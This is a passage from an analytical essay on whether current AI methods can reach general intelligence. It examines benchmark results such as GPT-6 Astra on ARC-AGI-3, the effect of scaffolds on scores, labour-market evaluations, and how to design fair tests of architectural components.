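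Bakshi's main thesis is that the constraints can't be reduced to one another, so progress on one won't automatically bring progress on the rest. Bakshi infers that neither a single architectural advance nor scaling alone can produce AGI. But properties that can't be reduced to one another can still improve together, as when one training programme increases both strength and stamina. Whether one method improves several abilities at once is an empirical question, and Bakshi offers five predictions to test it.

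One is that progress in connecting words to things in the world will not transfer to causal reasoning. The evidence against it would be a rank correlation above 0.7 between scores on the two kinds of test, across at least ten families of leading models within the same 12 months. (A rank correlation of 1 means that both tests put the models in the same order.)

None of the late-2026 results described below pairs these two kinds of test, so they can't settle the prediction. The threshold is also a poor measure of transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which many different abilities correlated strongly with pretraining compute. Models pretrained with more compute would then tend to rank higher on both tests, even if neither ability helped the other. Easy tests can instead hide transfer, because a ranking can't separate models that tie. Ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results*,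 for example, all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

Another prediction is that no single architectural advance will produce proportional gains in both embodied tasks and formal reasoning within one generation of models. A single release would refute this if its gains on the two kinds of benchmark were within a factor of two of each other, using the same weights and no task-specific fine-tuning. Bakshi suggests testing the embodied tasks with simulated robots.

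OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports gains in mathematics, science and operating a computer, but operating a computer is not the kind of embodied task Bakshi means, so this prediction is also untested. The prediction also doesn't specify how to measure a gain. Suppose a new model improves from 96% to 98% in mathematics and from 40% to 64% in robot control. The gain in robot control is 12 times as large in percentage points, but the share of errors removed is 50% in mathematics and 40% in robot control, which would refute the prediction.

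Current results undermine Bakshi's main illustration, which is the drop in scores between two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark. OpenAI's o3 scored about 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. ARC Prize then released ARC-AGI-2, on which similar models scored from single digits to about 20%, and the winner of the 2025 competition reached about 24%. Bakshi calls this the argument "in miniature" because spending more compute on one benchmark hadn't produced an efficient general ability. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also cite low scores on ARC-AGI-2.

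But the reset that Bakshi describes lasted little more than a year. GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% by July 2026, the month Bakshi's paper appeared, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% in the 2026 competition, where entries had to run under tight limits on compute.

### Assessing GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good subject for an assessment because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both how the model performed and what it wrote while playing. The ARC-AGI-3 environments are turn-based games that players have to work out without instructions. Members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for puzzle skill, could solve all the games.

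ARC Prize used two scaffolds. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

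More reasoning usually helped with the standard scaffold, probably because the model had to recover its understanding of the game from its notes before each action. It made little difference with the adapted scaffold.

This evidence supports the following assessment of the agent, meaning the model together with its scaffold:

| Function | Assessment | Where the system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial state | Met in these games | Written reasoning in the model, with the scaffold carrying it between requests |
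| Lasting memory | Partly met | The scaffold, which can save facts and plans |
| World model | Met in these games, uncertain elsewhere | The model, its notes and programs it writes |
| Agency | Met for exploring and pursuing a goal in these games, partly met in paid work | The model, which the scaffold calls repeatedly |

**Serial state.** One of Astra's notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn and the player's position, load and direction. Astra can update this summary after each move. Writing down its progress also lets the agent get around the depth limit of a single pass. How well this works depends on the scaffold, as the difference between 62.7% and 98.6% at maximum effort shows.

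**Lasting memory.** The notes last for only one game environment. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a month of practice would make Astra play better the next month. A scaffold can save facts for that long, but skills that improve with practice are harder to write down, and these results provide no evidence that Astra retains them.

**World model.** Astra represented the rules of each game in a shorthand it invented, and used them to plan sequences of actions. In a third scaffold, called PRO-LONG, it could also run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote four separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. Astra built this explicit world model during the game, so a designer may not have to supply one in advance. But the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so their rules are much easier to program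 than the behaviour of customers or patients.

**Agency.** With the adapted scaffold and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average, so it explored efficiently rather than trying everything. It also had to work out the goal, which the game's designer had set. These results provide no evidence that Astra forms its own goals, but most definitions of AGI don't require a system to do so.

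GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100% with the adapted scaffold and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

### Longer and less tidy work

Games can't show how well an agent handles a real job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Epoch AI, a research group, gave agents tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees.

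| Test, November 2026 | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Up to 27 hours for public models | Mostly software tasks, with checkable answers and a 50% success rate |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21% for GPT-6 Astra | Paid freelance projects, with both figures published by Anthropic |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 | Average grades, where no model met the full standard on any task |

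METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025. So the agents are improving quickly at work as well as at games, but even the best one matches a professional on fewer than half of the index's projects.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that in research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are failures of judgement, and none clearly shows that the models lack state, memory or a world model. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but their grades on Epoch's own tasks differed by 17 points,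 so benchmark scores are an uncertain guide to this kind of work.

### Whether present methods are enough

Some researchers think more scale, reinforcement learning and better scaffolds will be enough, or already have been. In a *Nature* article that Subasioglu and Subasioglu discuss, Chen and colleagues argue that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, and that performance should settle the question even though nobody can fully explain how their abilities arose. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described GPT-6 Astra as AGI. Bratton and colleagues put more weight on organising many agents, whose combined abilities could exceed those of any one model.

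The best evidence for this view is how quickly specific gaps have closed. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% less than two months later. The scaffold was the same, so the models themselves had improved. OpenAI attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which mostly concern training. The scaffold then closed much of the remaining gap.

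It is less certain that the architecture stayed the same. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). If OpenAI also changed the network, the improvement would be partly evidence for a new component.

Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, and he sees Astra's notes as vindication. The notes support the view that such models are useful, but they don't show that a designer has to build in a separate symbolic module, since Astra may have learned to write its models through ordinary training. Marcus disputes Brockman's claim and says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks, and the results from the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI are consistent with that.

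Google DeepMind's leaders also see gaps, though they expect them to close. In January 2026, co-founder Demis Hassabis said that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). According to dig.watch's *DeepMind chief outlines limits of current AGI systems*, he said at a summit in New Delhi that models can't update their knowledge once deployed, plan poorly over long periods, and make unexpected errors on simple tasks.

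In September, Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Their opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They acknowledge that present systems still fail at some basic tasks but write, "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Legg's view that it is too early to say AGI has arrived. The French article *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* quotes the directors as saying the technology still lacks consistency and creativity.

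Consistency, creativity and long-term planning are functional requirements, and better training might be enough to meet them. Continual learning is the gap most likely to need a change in architecture, if it means acquiring skills during use and not only saving facts. Even then, a developer could first try regularly retraining the system on its experience.

### What a success or a failure can show

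The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for declaring the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9% score. The model and the adapted scaffold achieved that score together, which shows that the combination has whatever these games require. The score can't show that the system has everything a general intelligence needs, because the games don't require some abilities, such as learning a trade over a year. ARC Prize says that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

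Low scores have also misled people. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 made it look unable to explore or to learn from what it found. OpenAI's staff found from the transcripts that the official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history instead of dropping its oldest messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

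The scaffold was only part of the problem. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, and the model remained below that level even with a suitable scaffold. Astra's later success also came partly from a better model. An assessor who saw only the 13.3% score could not have told whether the world model, the memory, the training or the software around the network was responsible.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, provides a more extreme example. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model a verified score of 30.16%, while Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95% for the same model in the company's scaffold. The company tested its own product, and the two scores may not come from the same set of games, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

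Subasioglu and Subasioglu add that a test score reflects exposure to the material as well as ability. A system may fail because its training never covered the material, or succeed because its training included the same questions. ARC-AGI-3 reduces this problem by using new games and keeping some of them private, but the problem is harder to avoid in most tests of knowledge and professional skill.

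### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test of a component has to keep several things the same for every system:

- the training data and the total compute used in training
- the scaffold, including tools and access to saved notes
- the time, the number of attempts and the amount of text the system may produce
- the tasks, which should be new to all the systems

These conditions can conflict. ARC Prize's standard scaffold gives every model the same interface, which makes comparisons between companies fair in one sense. But it deletes the models' earlier reasoning, and this handicaps OpenAI's models because OpenAI trains them to work with that reasoning in view. A person who forgot their thoughts after each move and had only a notepad would also play badly. ARC Prize now reports scores for both scaffolds, which is better than choosing one. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the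 games with the standard scaffold, but someone who only cares about what the whole system can do has no reason to require that.

The human players of ARC-AGI-3 had no notepad or code interpreter. ARC Prize therefore treats Astra's results with PRO-LONG as the performance of a model with its tools, not as a direct comparison with those players.

To find out whether a component is needed, an assessor should also test it alongside the alternatives. Suppose four versions of an agent do the same job for six months, and these are their success rates at the end:

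| | No saved notes | Saved notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 20% | 60% |
| Weights that change during use | 50% | 62% |

The right column shows that notes provide nearly all the benefit of changing the weights, which would seem essential from the left column alone. If the last figure were 85%, changing the weights would add something that these notes can't provide, and the case for building in that ability would be much stronger. Even then, an agent that kept better notes might close the gap.
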